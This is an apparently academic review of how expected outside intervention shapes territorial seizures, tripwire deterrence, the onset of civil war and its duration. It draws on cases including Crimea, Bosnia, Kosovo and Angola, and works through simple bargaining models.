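These counts include only gains, so without the number of failed seizures and failed threats, they do not show that a seizure is more likely to succeed than a threat. The count of coerced cessions also omits land that a state gave up because of a private threat or because it saw a threat coming. Even so, a theory of bargaining in which A makes a demand and B then answers it leaves out the way states have usually taken land.

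In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare after 1945, while attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than scholars had thought. Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small region and tried to avoid war, increasingly choosing places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

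Altman concludes that the danger of war, rather than a norm against changing borders, holds challengers back. Such a norm should have reduced small seizures too, but seizures of places with these low-risk features did not decline.

Seizing a small target can still lead to war, and Altman calls these seizures a calculated gamble. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, reports that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945. In 1982, for example, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, which had fewer than 2,000 inhabitants, and Britain sent a fleet to take them back.

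### Crimea in 2014

At the end of February 2014, days after Ukraine's president fled Kyiv, armed men in unmarked uniforms took over the parliament building in Crimea. They and others like them soon surrounded Ukrainian bases across the peninsula. The Russian government denied that they were Russian soldiers, but President Putin later admitted that Russian troops had taken part. The new authorities held a referendum under occupation on 16 March, and Russia annexed Crimea two days later.

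Altman points out that Russia could have threatened to attack unless Ukraine gave up Crimea, but it made no such demand. It took the peninsula and gambled that nobody would go to war over it. According to the US Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles of territory, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with only one Ukrainian casualty.

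Several terms in the rule favoured Russia (A) over Ukraine (B) and its possible helpers in the West (C). Crimea was about 4 percent of Ukraine's territory, so z was small by area. The penalty a was low because no ally had promised to fight for Ukraine. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders but not to defend them. Because the soldiers wore unmarked uniforms, foreign governments spent the first days arguing about whose they were. Joining would have meant fighting a nuclear power, so k was very high.

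Ukraine's own decision also mattered. Its forces in Crimea mostly held their fire, and in late March the government ordered them to leave, so outsiders had no battle to join. The National Interest's *South China Sea* argues that whether a state tries to retake lost land at once or waits depends on the land's value and the seizure's visibility. Crimea, with the naval base at Sevastopol, was extremely valuable, and after the annexation its loss was obvious. Ukraine waited anyway, which suggests that its poor odds in a fight mattered at least as much as those two factors.

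Western governments responded with sanctions and excluded Russia from the G8, the group of leading industrial countries. In 2022, when Russia attacked all of Ukraine and Ukraine fought back, Western governments supplied weapons and money on a vast scale, but still no combat troops. The contrast fits a rule in which C's help grows with the stakes, but Ukraine's resistance could also explain much of it.

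It is harder to say whether Russia limited itself to Crimea to keep outsiders out. It already had thousands of troops there under a lease, a sympathetic population and a base it feared losing. These would have been reasons to take Crimea and stop there even if no Western power could have intervened. Russia also stopped only briefly, and within weeks it was supporting an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine.

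### Tripwires

Schelling's remedy was to put a few of C's soldiers in the way. This tripwire force is too small to stop an attack or slow it much. It is meant to ensure that A cannot take the land without killing C's troops, which would make it very hard for C's government to stand aside.

In the rule, a tripwire raises *a* and removes the ambiguity. If the deaths of its soldiers raised C's penalty for staying out to 0.25, the probability that C would join a dispute over three tenths of the good would rise from 0.22 to 0.62. The dissertation *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018) argues that such a force can do more for its low initial cost than scholars have recognized, because nationalism makes it hard for the defender to back down.

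Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that the deaths of a few soldiers would force a government to fight. The killing of American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993 led the United States to withdraw. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men, yet President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. Surveys testing for a tripwire effect have given mixed results. A government worried about being dragged into a war can also bring its troops home before any attack.

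They also object that A may attack even if it expects C to respond, as long as C will arrive too late. In the example where A had dug in, the tripwire raises q from 0.06 to 0.46. But C's late help is worth half as much as timely help, so A's overall chance of winning falls by only 0.09, compared with 0.25 if C could arrive in time.

German planning before 1914 fits this objection well. The army's leaders assumed Britain would enter the war if they marched through Belgium, but they planned to do it anyway because they expected British troops to arrive too late to matter. They put q near 1 and were not deterred, because they thought d was close to zero. Reiter and Poast argue that a substantial British force in Belgium before the crisis would have deterred Germany by slowing its advance. Belgium's chief of staff thought the fortress city of Liège needed 60,000 defenders, but it had 25,000 when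 the Germans came.

In March 1949, when Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of South Korea, Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, and Stalin refused. By September, the North Koreans put the number at between 500 and 2,400. Stalin approved an invasion in April 1950, but insisted that it be quick so that the Americans would have no time to respond.

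The documents show that Stalin cared about the troops and about speed. They are weaker evidence that the withdrawal changed his mind, because in the meantime the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and the Communists had won in China. Reiter and Poast do not claim that the withdrawal was necessary or sufficient for the invasion.

The best defense of tripwires against this criticism is in Altman's work, although it predates their article. In his 2018 slides for the research firm NSI, Altman says tripwires are often the best tool for deterring faits accomplis. The German and North Korean attackers aimed to overrun whole countries and had accepted a major war, unlike a challenger who wants to take an empty island without one. If challengers look for places with no garrison, even a few soldiers might lead them to choose another target or give up.

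That reply also has weaknesses. States may put garrisons in the places they care most about, and challengers could be avoiding those places for that reason rather than because of the soldiers. West Berlin, which the slides cite as a precedent, is poor evidence because, according to Reiter and Poast, the archives contain no Soviet plan to invade it. The slides also warn that placing a tripwire can be a provocation, that allied troops may not be enough, and that American troops may not be worth the risk.

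Reiter and Poast prefer sending forces large enough to change the local balance, or giving B enough weapons to change it itself. But a larger force would not help much if it were in the wrong place or faced an enemy willing to wait, such as North Vietnam. It could also embolden B. For small seizures, the two views differ less than they seem to, because quite a small number of soldiers may be enough to turn an easy seizure into a battle.

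### Other reasons for aiming low

A state may seize a small piece of land for reasons unrelated to outsiders. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the land's material or ethnic value cannot explain most of these disputes since 1945. They think that states more often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and that the cause is often officers trying to advance their careers. The dissertation *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means* finds that growing turbulence at home leads to seizures.

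These accounts explain why a state seizes land at all, but fear of intervention may still explain why it seizes so little. Even an officer eager for a victory has reason to choose an island that nobody will go to war over. A preference for empty, ungarrisoned land doesn't prove that the state fears intervention, because such land is also the least likely to make B fight.

A better test would compare challengers whose targets have possible protectors with similar challengers whose targets have none. If seizures are just as small where no outsider would come, fear of outsiders does not explain their size. The comparison should also separate protectors by resolve, since in the example above A limits its aims only if k is between about 0.12 and 0.25. Pooling protectors in that range with those sure to stay out or sure to intervene could hide the effect.

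Changes over time would also help tell the two explanations apart. A challenger worried about the protector should want more from the same neighbour when the protector is busy with another war, and less when the protector has just renewed its promise. Careerism gives no particular reason to expect that pattern. Officers seeking to advance their careers should also choose conspicuous targets, whereas a challenger worried about the protector should prefer obscure ones, or land that the protector's treaty does not cover.

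The most direct evidence would be a planning record of leaders rejecting a larger operation because of what a named outsider would do. Stalin's questions about American troops come close, but they influenced when he approved an invasion and how fast he wanted it to go, and the plan was still to take all of South Korea.

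## Whether expected intervention encourages or prevents civil war

In a civil war, a government fights a group within its own borders, and an outside power, C, may help either side. B is the side C would help, and A is the other side.

There are two opposite predictions about how expected intervention affects the risk of civil war. One is that a weak group may rebel because it hopes outsiders will rescue it. The other is that a group may decide not to rebel because it fears outsiders will rescue the government. Both could be true, since they concern help for different sides, but neither follows from the simplest bargaining model.

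### Better treatment or more rebellion

*Ethnic Bargaining in the Shadow of Third-Party Intervention* (Cetinyan 2002) tries to explain why weak ethnic groups rebel about as often as strong ones, even though they are less likely to win. It argues that governments offer strong groups more and weak groups less, so a group's strength doesn't affect how likely it is to fight. A foreign backer makes a group stronger, so it should improve the state's treatment of the group without changing the chance of rebellion, which is the neutrality result applied to minorities.

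If governments bargain as Cetinyan supposes, they are harshest towards groups that nobody would help, so outsiders should not intervene most often for the groups that governments treat worst. He found support for the model in Minorities at Risk, a data set on communal groups that face discrimination or have organised politically.

Finding no link between backing and rebellion supports the model only modestly, because poor measures of backing would hide a link even if one existed. The data may also leave out some of the clearest examples of the effect Cetinyan describes, because researchers might never have classed a minority as "at risk" if its government treated it well for fear of its backer.

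*A Bargaining Theory of Minority Demands* (Jenne 2004) models a minority, its government and an outside supporter such as a national homeland. If the minority believes it has strong support, it raises its demands, even if the government has credibly promised to protect its rights. Its demands can go from affirmative action to cultural autonomy to secession. If it believes it has no support, it accommodates the government, even under severe repression.

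Jenne tested this on the Hungarians of Vojvodina, a province in northern Serbia, by following their demands through the 1990s. Lasting economic differences and old grievances cannot easily explain demands that rise and fall within a decade. The Hungarians did not go to war, so the case is evidence only that backing affects demands, which Cetinyan's model also implies.

Cetinyan's and Jenne's theories differ over what the minority and the government know. In Cetinyan's model, the government takes the minority's outside backing into account and treats the minority better. Jenne emphasises what the minority believes, and a government that thinks the backing is imaginary has no reason to make concessions because of it.

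### Rescue as insurance

In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly endorsed a responsibility to help protect populations from genocide, ethnic cleansing and other mass crimes, with force as a possible last resort. Kuperman (2008) argued in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* that this emerging norm causes some of the violence it is meant to prevent.

Kuperman argues that governments usually commit mass killings in retaliation for a rebellion. He cites a count of 44 episodes between 1943 and 1988. In at least 30 of them, the victims' group had challenged the state's authority. The prospect of rescue makes rebellion more attractive, but rescuers usually come too late, or do too little, to protect civilians from the retaliation. Some rebel leaders therefore take reckless risks. Others commit what Kuperman calls fraud, provoking attacks on their own people to bring outsiders in.

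Few groups take such risks. Of 268 disadvantaged groups that the political scientist Ted Gurr identified in data from 1995, only 22 were fighting a guerrilla war of at least medium size. To find out why some groups rebel, Kuperman interviewed at least a dozen leaders from each of two that did so in the 1990s, the Bosnian Muslims and the Kosovo Albanians. He checked their accounts against press reports from the time and interviews with their political opponents.

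### Bosnia

In 1991, Bosnia was a republic of Yugoslavia. Muslims, now usually called Bosniaks, were its largest group, and Serbs made up almost a third of the population. Serb and Yugoslav forces had just seized about a third of neighbouring Croatia after it seceded. Bosnia was less well armed than Croatia.

Bosnia's Muslim leaders agreed to stay in a smaller Yugoslavia, and later to divide Bosnia into ethnic cantons before independence, but they backed out of both plans. They declared independence in March 1992. Serb forces then launched an offensive and within weeks held about 70 percent of the republic. About 100,000 people died before the Dayton Accords of 1995, which divided Bosnia in a similar way to the canton plan.

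Most of the leaders told Kuperman that they had expected a Serb attack. They also knew they could not win alone. Hasan Cengic, who ran secret arms purchases, described their side as "very, very, very weak". All the Muslim officials interviewed said they had believed that foreign recognition would bring protection. Omer Behmen, a senior figure in the ruling party, said the important thing was to hold out until other countries intervened.

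The timing of the secession supports their account. Bosnia's leaders did not secede in the summer of 1991, when Serb forces were stretched thin in Croatia but foreign governments were not ready to recognise Bosnia. They seceded the following March, once the United States and the European Community had promised recognition, even though their own military preparations were months from complete. Leaders relying on their own army would have had good reason to secede in the summer rather than in March.

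The interviews date from around 1999 and 2000, after NATO had intervened, so the leaders may have remembered being more confident of rescue than they had been. President Alija Izetbegovic's complaint in February 1993 that "our expectations have been betrayed" is closer to the event, but he had a reason to shame Western governments into doing more.

It is less clear that these leaders were counting on humanitarian intervention. Izetbegovic said he had expected foreign governments to defend a state they had recognised, and the expulsion of Iraq from Kuwait in 1991 had encouraged several officials. Kuperman's definition of humanitarian intervention excludes collective defence against cross-border aggression. His Bosnian evidence therefore bears more on expected rescue in general than on a norm of protecting civilians.

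Bosnia might still have gone to war if its leaders had expected no help. Most of them said they would still have seceded, but only after arming better and winning more foreign support. Some also rejected the canton plan because they thought Serbia and Croatia would use it as a first step towards partitioning Bosnia. This commitment problem would have existed without any hope of rescue. Kuperman argues that the decisive faction rejected the plan because it thought war could win a unified Bosnia, but he accepts that nobody can know what the leaders would otherwise have done.

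The two sides seem to have drawn different conclusions from American policy. American officials encouraged Izetbegovic to abandon the canton plan and hoped that recognition would deter the Serbs. Bosnia's leaders inferred that the West would protect them, but the Serbs attacked anyway. Kuperman describes the American policy as a bluff.

In the model's terms, qB was probably much higher than qA, and if the gap is large enough, no division is acceptable to both sides. If the Serbs had been equally sure of intervention, they would have had a reason to settle for less. *External Intervention, Identity, and Civil War* (Sambanis, Skaperdas and Wohlforth, 2017) credits Wagner with a general version of this point. A credible promise to intervene should reduce uncertainty and make violence less likely, but many promises are not credible.

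### Kosovo

Kosovo's Albanians kept the peace for years and then rebelled. Serbia revoked the province's autonomy in 1989 and removed Albanians from most government jobs. Albanians were 80 to 90 percent of the population, but for eight years most followed Ibrahim Rugova's policy of passive resistance. The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) began a full-scale rebellion in early 1998, and Serbian forces killed several hundred civilians that year. After NATO started bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999, Yugoslav and Serbian forces expelled about 850,000 Albanians and killed about 10,000 people. Yugoslavia gave in after 11 weeks of bombing.

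KLA leaders spoke openly about their strategy. Emrush Xhemajli, one of the founders, said they knew their attacks would have no military value and meant them to make the enemy more vicious. A press report from 1993 had already described a plan to retreat to the mountains and hold out until Western forces attacked, so the leaders did not invent this explanation after the strategy had worked.

But the 1993 report also shows that hope of rescue was not enough to start a rebellion. In December 1992, President George H. W. Bush had threatened to intervene in Kosovo, and the province stayed fairly quiet for another five years. In 1997, large numbers of weapons became available from Albania. Kuperman argues that nobody expected to defeat the Serbs, and that the weapons mattered because they let the KLA provoke them. He may be right, but Western threats had also become stronger in 1996 and 1997,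 so the timing cannot show how much each change contributed.

Threats to intervene also affected the Yugoslav government. In October 1998, NATO threatened air strikes to protect civilians, and President Slobodan Milosevic agreed to a ceasefire and pulled troops out. This helped the KLA to regroup, reoccupy the territory the troops had left, and resume its attacks.

Kuperman thinks the United States could have encouraged de-escalation by promising to stay out as long as the Serbs attacked only rebels, not civilians. His later essay *Why R2P Backfires and How to Fix It* similarly recommends that outsiders not intervene on humanitarian grounds in ways that help rebels unless the state has targeted civilians. This rule would give a government a reason not to attack civilians, but rebels could still gain by provoking it to do so.

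Kuperman also offers six possible reasons why a government would fight rather than compromise, including wishful thinking, leaders' private interests and a desire to discourage other groups from rebelling, but he does not settle which applied. Both his cases ended in rebellion, and he leaves a larger sample to future research. *Gambling on Humanitarian Intervention* (Crawford and Kuperman, 2006) includes sceptics who question whether intervention is to blame for civil violence at all.

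### Promises to stop atrocities

Moral hazard often arises because an insurer cannot see how careful its customer is. In 2009, Rauchhaus applied the economics of this relationship to humanitarian intervention, treating the outside power as the insurer. If the outside power could tell that rebels had provoked the violence, it could refuse to help them. But NATO bombed Yugoslavia even though its own confidential minutes described the KLA as "the main initiator of the violence". Better information would not have removed the moral hazard, because an outside power that wants to save civilians will find it hard to abandon them over something the rebels did.

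Auger, Chang and Sanders (2017) conclude that the literature explains the moral hazard problem in theory but does not settle what it means for the overall effectiveness of humanitarian intervention.

In *The Road to Hell?*, Kydd and Straus (2013) modelled the debate over whether a promise to intervene deters atrocities or encourages rebellions. They found that outsiders can limit the harmful effects if they are fairly neutral and impose other penalties on the leaders who decide to fight.

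A variation on the earlier bargaining example shows why those other costs matter. The government makes a single demand, and only the minority knows its own cost of fighting, which can be anything from 0 to 0.4. War costs the government 0.1. Atrocities would cost the minority another 0.1, and both sides know this.

| What both sides expect from C | Risk of war | Atrocities if there is war |
|---|---|---|
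| Nothing | 25% | Yes |
| A late rescue that halves the harm from atrocities | 31% | Yes, half as severe |
| A threat that prevents atrocities | 38% | No |
| The same threat, plus a penalty of 0.15 on the government for fighting at all | 19% | No |

The late rescue makes wars with atrocities more common, as Kuperman fears. But because each of these wars is less severe, the expected harm from atrocities still falls by more than a third. Preventing atrocities altogether makes war even more likely, because the two sides together have less to lose by fighting. Meirowitz and colleagues found a similar effect when outsiders made war less destructive. A penalty for fighting reverses this effect in this example, because the government then makes a safer demand.

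The table assumes that both sides believe C. Kuperman doubts that outsiders could intervene reliably enough to deter atrocities everywhere. At least 16 places suffered major civil violence in the 1990s, and intervening in all of them would have taken hundreds of thousands of troops at once.

### When outsiders would help the government

Cunningham (2016), in *Preventing Civil War*, studies outside help for the government, so the would-be rebels are A and the government is B. He argues that this help can be so overwhelming that rebels would have almost no chance of winning, and that dissidents who expect such help do not start a civil war.

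This result is compatible with Cetinyan's because neutrality applies only while A still has a threat to bargain with. In the base example, A loses that threat once expected intervention cuts its chance of winning by 0.5.

A government that expects a foreign power to rescue it also has less reason to treat its people well. Cunningham predicts that such governments will be more repressive and that people will turn to forms of dissent other than civil war. He tested this on states in hierarchical relationships, in which a weaker state accepts some authority from a stronger one. The weaker states had fewer civil wars, more repression and more of the other forms of dissent.

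Stronger states may prefer to take on clients that are already stable, which would make their protection look more effective than it is. But this would not explain why those countries had more dissent. The two findings together are therefore better evidence for Cunningham's argument than the low rate of civil war alone.

Gibilisco and Montero (2022), in *Do Major-Power Interventions Encourage the Onset of Civil Conflict?*, cite the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with communist states in Eastern Europe. Moscow claimed the right to intervene in other communist countries if their system was under threat, and in the paper's data, no member had a civil conflict during the Cold War. But this depends on what counts as a civil conflict, since Soviet troops crushed an armed uprising in Hungary, a member, in 1956.

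Sambanis and colleagues look at foreign help as a cause of civil war. They use the Cold War as a rough measure of expected intervention, because local groups had better reason to hope for a foreign patron during that period. Earlier research had found that ethnic polarization, meaning a population divided into a few large groups, made civil war more likely. They found this effect only during the Cold War. They do not regard this as conclusive, and the period differed from later years in many other ways, including the end of the European empires.

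Before Angola's civil war, rival movements each expected foreign support and thought they had a good chance of winning. Expected support for both sides may not cancel out if each side counts on its own patron but doubts that its rival's will help. Both will then demand more, and there may be no settlement that satisfies them.

### Estimating what rebels expected

Researchers cannot observe how likely potential rebels thought intervention was, and records of past interventions are a poor substitute. Suppose the United States would help rebels with probability 0.8 in 10 countries and 0.2 in another 90. The average across all 100 is 0.26. But if hope of help makes rebellion more likely, there might be 5 civil wars in the first group and 5 in the second. The United States would then intervene in about half of the wars, and someone who looked only at wars would think it almost twice as willing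 to intervene as it was.

Measures based on alliances or troops have a different problem, which is that the United States may station troops in a country because civil war is unlikely there. The troops would then appear to have kept the peace. These measures also miss much of the variation in how likely the United States is to intervene. North Korea, Iraq, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka all score zero on a common measure of American authority over other states, but Gibilisco and Montero estimate that the United States would be more likely to intervene in a civil war in the first two.

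To avoid relying on such measures, they built a structural model, which specifies the choices the parties face and estimates the preferences that best explain the parties' actions. They first model what would happen if a war broke out. The major powers each decide whether to intervene, based on the country's characteristics and what they expect one another to do. This gives an estimated probability of intervention for every country, including those that never had a civil war.

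In the model, the decision to start a war depends partly on those probabilities. Gibilisco and Montero look for the preferences that best reproduce the pattern of war, peace and intervention in the second half of the twentieth century. The absence of a rebellion is also evidence about what potential rebels expected. If a country had most of the usual risk factors for civil war but stayed at peace, one possible reason is that potential rebels expected a major power to help the government.

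Gibilisco and Montero found that a major power was generally more willing to intervene if it expected others to do so, either because allies could share the burden or because rivals were competing for control. The United States and France were an exception, since each had some incentive to let the other intervene instead.

Suppose each of two powers would intervene with probability 0.3 if sure the other would stay out, and 0.5 if sure the other would join. In equilibrium, each intervenes with probability 0.375. If one promises to stay out, the other's probability falls to 0.3, so the promise removes one power's help and makes the other's less likely. If one promises to join, the other's probability rises to 0.5.

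Gibilisco and Montero used their estimates to predict what would happen if the major powers committed to intervening more or less often. Less intervention would substantially raise the risk of civil war worldwide, while more would have little effect. They take this to mean that the major powers together were already deterring about as much civil war as they could. But if the United States alone committed to intervening more often, the risk would rise.

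The results for all the powers together suggest that Kuperman's cases are not typical. The American result fits them better, since the Bosnian and Kosovar leaders both looked to the United States for rescue. The results may differ because American intervention was more likely to help rebels, while other powers more often protected governments. Averaging the two kinds of help together could hide large effects in opposite directions.

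The estimates assume that everyone's expectations match the probabilities in the model. Bosnia's leaders expected much earlier and stronger help than they got. If many rebels make that mistake, the estimates of how they respond to a given chance of rescue will be wrong. The effect attributed to expected intervention could also come from some unmeasured characteristic of a country. The interviews avoid the first problem because they record what leaders said they believed, but they cannot show how many other groups stayed at peace for fear of intervention.

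The conflict with Sambanis and colleagues is sharper. They argue that without the prospect of intervention, ethnic polarization is not usually enough to cause a war, whereas Gibilisco and Montero estimate that a general withdrawal would lead to more wars. Both could be right if a withdrawal discouraged rebels who had hoped for a patron but encouraged a larger number who had feared the government's patron. To test this, researchers would need to estimate the expected help for each side separately.

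## What intervention does to the length and outcome of civil wars

Once a civil war has begun, outside help can lengthen or shorten it. Suppose A and B fight a series of battles, and each side gives up once it has lost five more battles than it has won. B, the side C might help, is weaker and wins each battle with probability 0.3.

| B's chance of winning each battle | Average length of the war | B's chance of winning the war |
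|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (no help) | 12 battles | 1% |
| 0.4 | 19 battles | 12% |
| 0.5 | 25 battles | 50% |
| 0.7 | 12 battles | 99% |
| 0.9 | 6 battles | Nearly 100% |

Outside help for B, the weaker side, doubles the length of the war if it makes the sides equal, because evenly matched opponents take longest to wear each other down. Overwhelming help for B halves the length by making A's defeat almost certain. An outsider could also halve it by helping A until B won only one battle in ten.

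C can prolong a war without changing who is likely to win. If C replaces B's losses so that B can fall ten battles behind before giving up, the war lasts 24 battles on average, but B still has only a 1 percent chance of winning.

These calculations leave out bargaining. Outside help prolongs a war only if something also prevents a deal, such as disagreement about future help. Suppose B is losing, another year of war would do B harm worth 0.05 of the disputed good, and C's intervention would improve B's terms by 0.3. B will fight on if it thinks C has more than a one in six chance of intervening. A could offer B better terms now if it agreed about that chance, but it has no reason to if it expects C to stay away.

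The two sides may know that help has arrived but disagree about its value. Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed (2017), in *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination*, model a government that is unsure how much outside support will add to the rebels' ability to fight. A government that underestimates this effect will offer the rebels too little.

### What the statistics show

Regan used monthly data on 150 conflicts between 1944 and 1999 to estimate how intervention changed how long wars lasted. Potter and Scott (2010) describe his 2002 results in *Issues in third-party intervention research and the role of destruction in conflict*. He had expected early help for the government to shorten wars and early help for the opposition to lengthen them. The battle example implies the same, because governments are usually stronger than rebels. Ilgaz (2019), in *Foreign Military, Economic, Diplomatic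 Interventions, and the Termination of Civil Wars*, cites data in which rebels had greater military capacity in only 5.1 percent of conflicts.

Regan found that early help for the government had no statistically detectable effect on the length of civil wars, while help for the opposition slightly lengthened them. When he accounted for whether the help was military or economic, intervention greatly increased the expected length, and wars in which outsiders intervened on both sides also lasted longer.

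His result for economic help may depend on what else outsiders were doing. Regan and Aydin added mediation to the analysis and let the effects of intervention fade over time. With these changes, mediation had a large effect on how long wars lasted, and economic intervention could shorten them.

*On the Duration of Civil War* contradicts Regan on help for rebels. It covers large-scale conflicts from 1960 to 2000 and finds that military intervention on the rebels' side shortens them. The size of the help might explain the disagreement. An outside army might raise B's chance of winning each battle from 0.3 to 0.9, while a supply of rifles might raise it only to 0.4. A study that included many small interventions could then find that helping rebels prolongs wars, while a study of large ones could find that it shortens them.

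Studies that measure only how long wars last can also miss a change in the outcome. Suppose that each month a war has a 0.5 percent chance of ending in victory for B and a 1.5 percent chance of ending in a settlement. If C's help changes both chances to 1 percent, the war will last just as long on average, but B's victory becomes twice as likely.

*Third-Party Intervention and the Civil War Process* (Balch-Lindsay, Enterline and Joyce, 2008) estimated the time to government victory, opposition victory and negotiated settlement separately. It found that help for one side brought that side victory sooner, whereas help for both sides delayed a settlement. This fits the battle example, in which one-sided help can be decisive but help for both sides mostly increases the losses each can bear.

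Ilgaz also separated the outcomes, and accounted for the order in which outsiders used military, economic and diplomatic means. He concluded that any kind of intervention strengthened the opposition, even military help for the government. Foreign backing may reduce a government's legitimacy. After the fall of Saddam Hussein, for example, American support made Iraq's new government look like a puppet. But a government is also most likely to need foreign troops when it is already losing, which may be why the help looks harmful.

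### Outsiders with aims of their own

C may have joined the war for something that neither A nor B is fighting over. Rwanda, for instance, sent troops into Congo in the 1990s partly to pursue the militias that had carried out the 1994 genocide. A settlement between the Congolese government and its domestic opponents would not have satisfied Rwanda if it left those militias in place.

Cunningham (2010), in *Blocking Resolution*, gives two reasons why such interventions prolong wars. They add another party that must approve a settlement, and that party usually has less incentive to negotiate than the domestic combatants because it suffers less from the war and expects to gain less from a deal.

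Cunningham classified the goals of all interventions in civil wars since the Second World War. Wars were substantially longer when outsiders had an independent agenda, and this effect was much larger than the effect of intervention in general. He suggests that these cases account for the usual finding that intervention prolongs civil wars. If he is right, the average effect is a poor guide to what to expect from an outsider that only wants B to win.

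The classification is difficult, though, because governments often misstate their goals. A state may also acquire separate aims during a long war, such as keeping control of a mine that its troops have occupied. The length of the war would then be a cause of those aims as well as a result of them.

Two outsiders can prolong a war by backing opposite sides. In *Competitive Intervention and its Consequences for Civil Wars*, Anderson (2015) calls it "competitive intervention" when different states give military aid to the government and the rebels at the same time. In the battle example, if aid let two evenly matched sides each fall ten battles behind before losing, instead of five, the average war would grow from 25 battles to 100.

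Each backer could try to break the stalemate by sending more aid, but that risks a direct clash with the other. According to the Irregular Warfare Podcast, backers therefore give their clients enough to avoid defeat but not enough for a decisive victory. According to the same podcast, competitive intervention halves the likelihood that a war will end, though a round figure from a podcast deserves less weight than a published estimate. If a war would otherwise have a 20 percent chance of ending each year, halving that would raise its average length from 5 years to 10.

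In *Competitive Intervention, Protracted Conflict, and the Global Prevalence of Civil War* (2019), Anderson analysed all civil wars between 1975 and 2009 and studied Angola's in detail. He argues that changes in competitive intervention explain why civil wars became shorter and less common later in that period. But the end of the Cold War also changed much else, including how willing the great powers were to sponsor peace talks, so the timing alone cannot establish his explanation.

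In Angola, Cuba sent troops to help the government, while South Africa supported the rebel movement UNITA. The two outside powers agreed in 1988 to withdraw, and the Angolan parties signed a peace agreement in 1991. This supports Anderson's argument. But UNITA went back to war after losing an election in 1992, even though most of its foreign support had gone. The war ended in 2002, weeks after government troops killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi.

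*Civil War Termination* (2013) examines 30 randomly chosen civil wars to find out what ended them. It finds fairly strong support for the idea that wars commonly end after a change in foreign intervention shifts the military balance. A change of leadership on either side can have the same effect.

This is compatible with intervention prolonging wars. Steady help can maintain a stalemate for years, and a sudden increase or withdrawal of help can end the stalemate. In Syria, Russian and Iranian help kept Bashar al-Assad's government in power against rebels who also had foreign backers. In late 2024, when Russia was preoccupied with its war in Ukraine and war with Israel had weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah, a rebel offensive overthrew Assad in less than two weeks.

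### A protector that wants to back the winner

So far, everyone has known which side C would help. Powell dropped that assumption in *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (2017). In a war of attrition, both sides suffer losses for as long as they fight, until one quits and the other takes the prize. Each knows its own staying power but is unsure of its opponent's. Sides with little staying power tend to quit early, so the longer a side keeps fighting, the tougher it looks.

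Powell adds a third party that can join either side. It prefers one side, but if it takes part it also wants to be on the winning side. It may gain or lose while the fighting continues. For example, a neighbour may profit from a long war by smuggling minerals out of the war zone, or may want the war to end because it has to shelter refugees.

He identifies a "boomerang" effect that makes it hard to predict which side the third party will join and tends to make coalitions unstable. A much simpler game than his can show how expected help may hurt the side it favours.

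Suppose A and B are in a dispute, an outside party C favours B, and A is tough with probability 0.4. If C joins B, a tough A will still win but a weak A will lose. If C joins A, A is sure to win. C values a victory for B at 1 and being on the winning side at 1.

Joining A gives C a payoff of 1. Joining B gives it 2 if A is weak and 0 if A is tough, so C prefers to join B only if the chance that A is tough is below one half. A can quit before C decides.

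- If A expects C to stay away from B, suppose a quarter of weak As quit. An A that fights on is then tough with probability 0.47, and C joins B.
- If A is sure that C will join B, suppose three quarters of weak As quit. An A that fights on is then tough with probability 0.73, and C joins A.

In both cases C does the opposite of what A expected. The result is stable only if A is unsure what C will do and exactly a third of weak As quit. An A that remains is then tough with probability one half, and C is equally willing to join either side, so even someone who knew all of C's preferences could not predict which side it would choose.

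The threat of C's help benefits B here because it makes a weak A more likely to give up before C has to decide whether to help. But if A persists, B is in danger, because persistence is evidence that A is tough. The more reason A had to fear C, the stronger this evidence is.

This result depends on how much C values backing the winner. If that value were only 0.25, C would join B in both cases above. A protector with a large stake in B's survival should therefore be easier to predict than a neighbour that mainly wants good relations with whoever governs next.

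### Wars that attract interveners

The main objection to the statistics is that outsiders do not choose wars at random. They may enter wars that are already long or stalemated. Intervention would then be correlated with long wars even if it had no effect on their length.

A longer war gives outsiders more time to join, so wars with intervention can last longer on average even if intervention has no effect on their length. Suppose half of all wars last 2 years and half last 10, whatever outsiders do, and each war has a 10 percent chance per year of attracting its first intervener. Wars with an intervener will then last 8.2 years on average, compared with 4.4 years for the others.

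Monthly data such as Regan's can correct for this by letting researchers compare wars that have already lasted equally long, but they do not correct for outsiders choosing the wars that are hardest to end. Potter and Scott point out that if intense ethnic conflicts both attract interveners and are hard to settle, intervention will look more harmful than it is.

Elbadawi and Sambanis (2000), in *External interventions and the duration of civil wars*, tried to solve this problem by using expected rather than actual intervention to explain how long wars lasted. They estimated how likely each war was to attract outside intervention. Intervention was more likely in wars with many casualties or if there had already been a war in the previous period, and less likely in ethnic wars.

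They found that expected intervention was associated with longer wars. Potter and Scott report that this conclusion was specifically about help for rebels. They reasoned that outside help increases the rebels' capabilities and lets them continue resisting. They distinguish such partisan help from multilateral peace operations, which usually arrive at the end of a war or after a ceasefire.

Potter and Scott consider the correction effective. But the correction, like Campbell's study of alliances, needs a predictor that has no other link to the result. Casualties are a doubtful choice, because heavy losses may exhaust the combatants or make them less willing to compromise. An earlier period of war is just as doubtful, because it may mean the dispute is hard to settle.

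Elbadawi and Sambanis's finding, like Gibilisco and Montero's estimates, is direct evidence about hope of rescue only if the combatants' own forecasts of intervention roughly matched the calculated probabilities.

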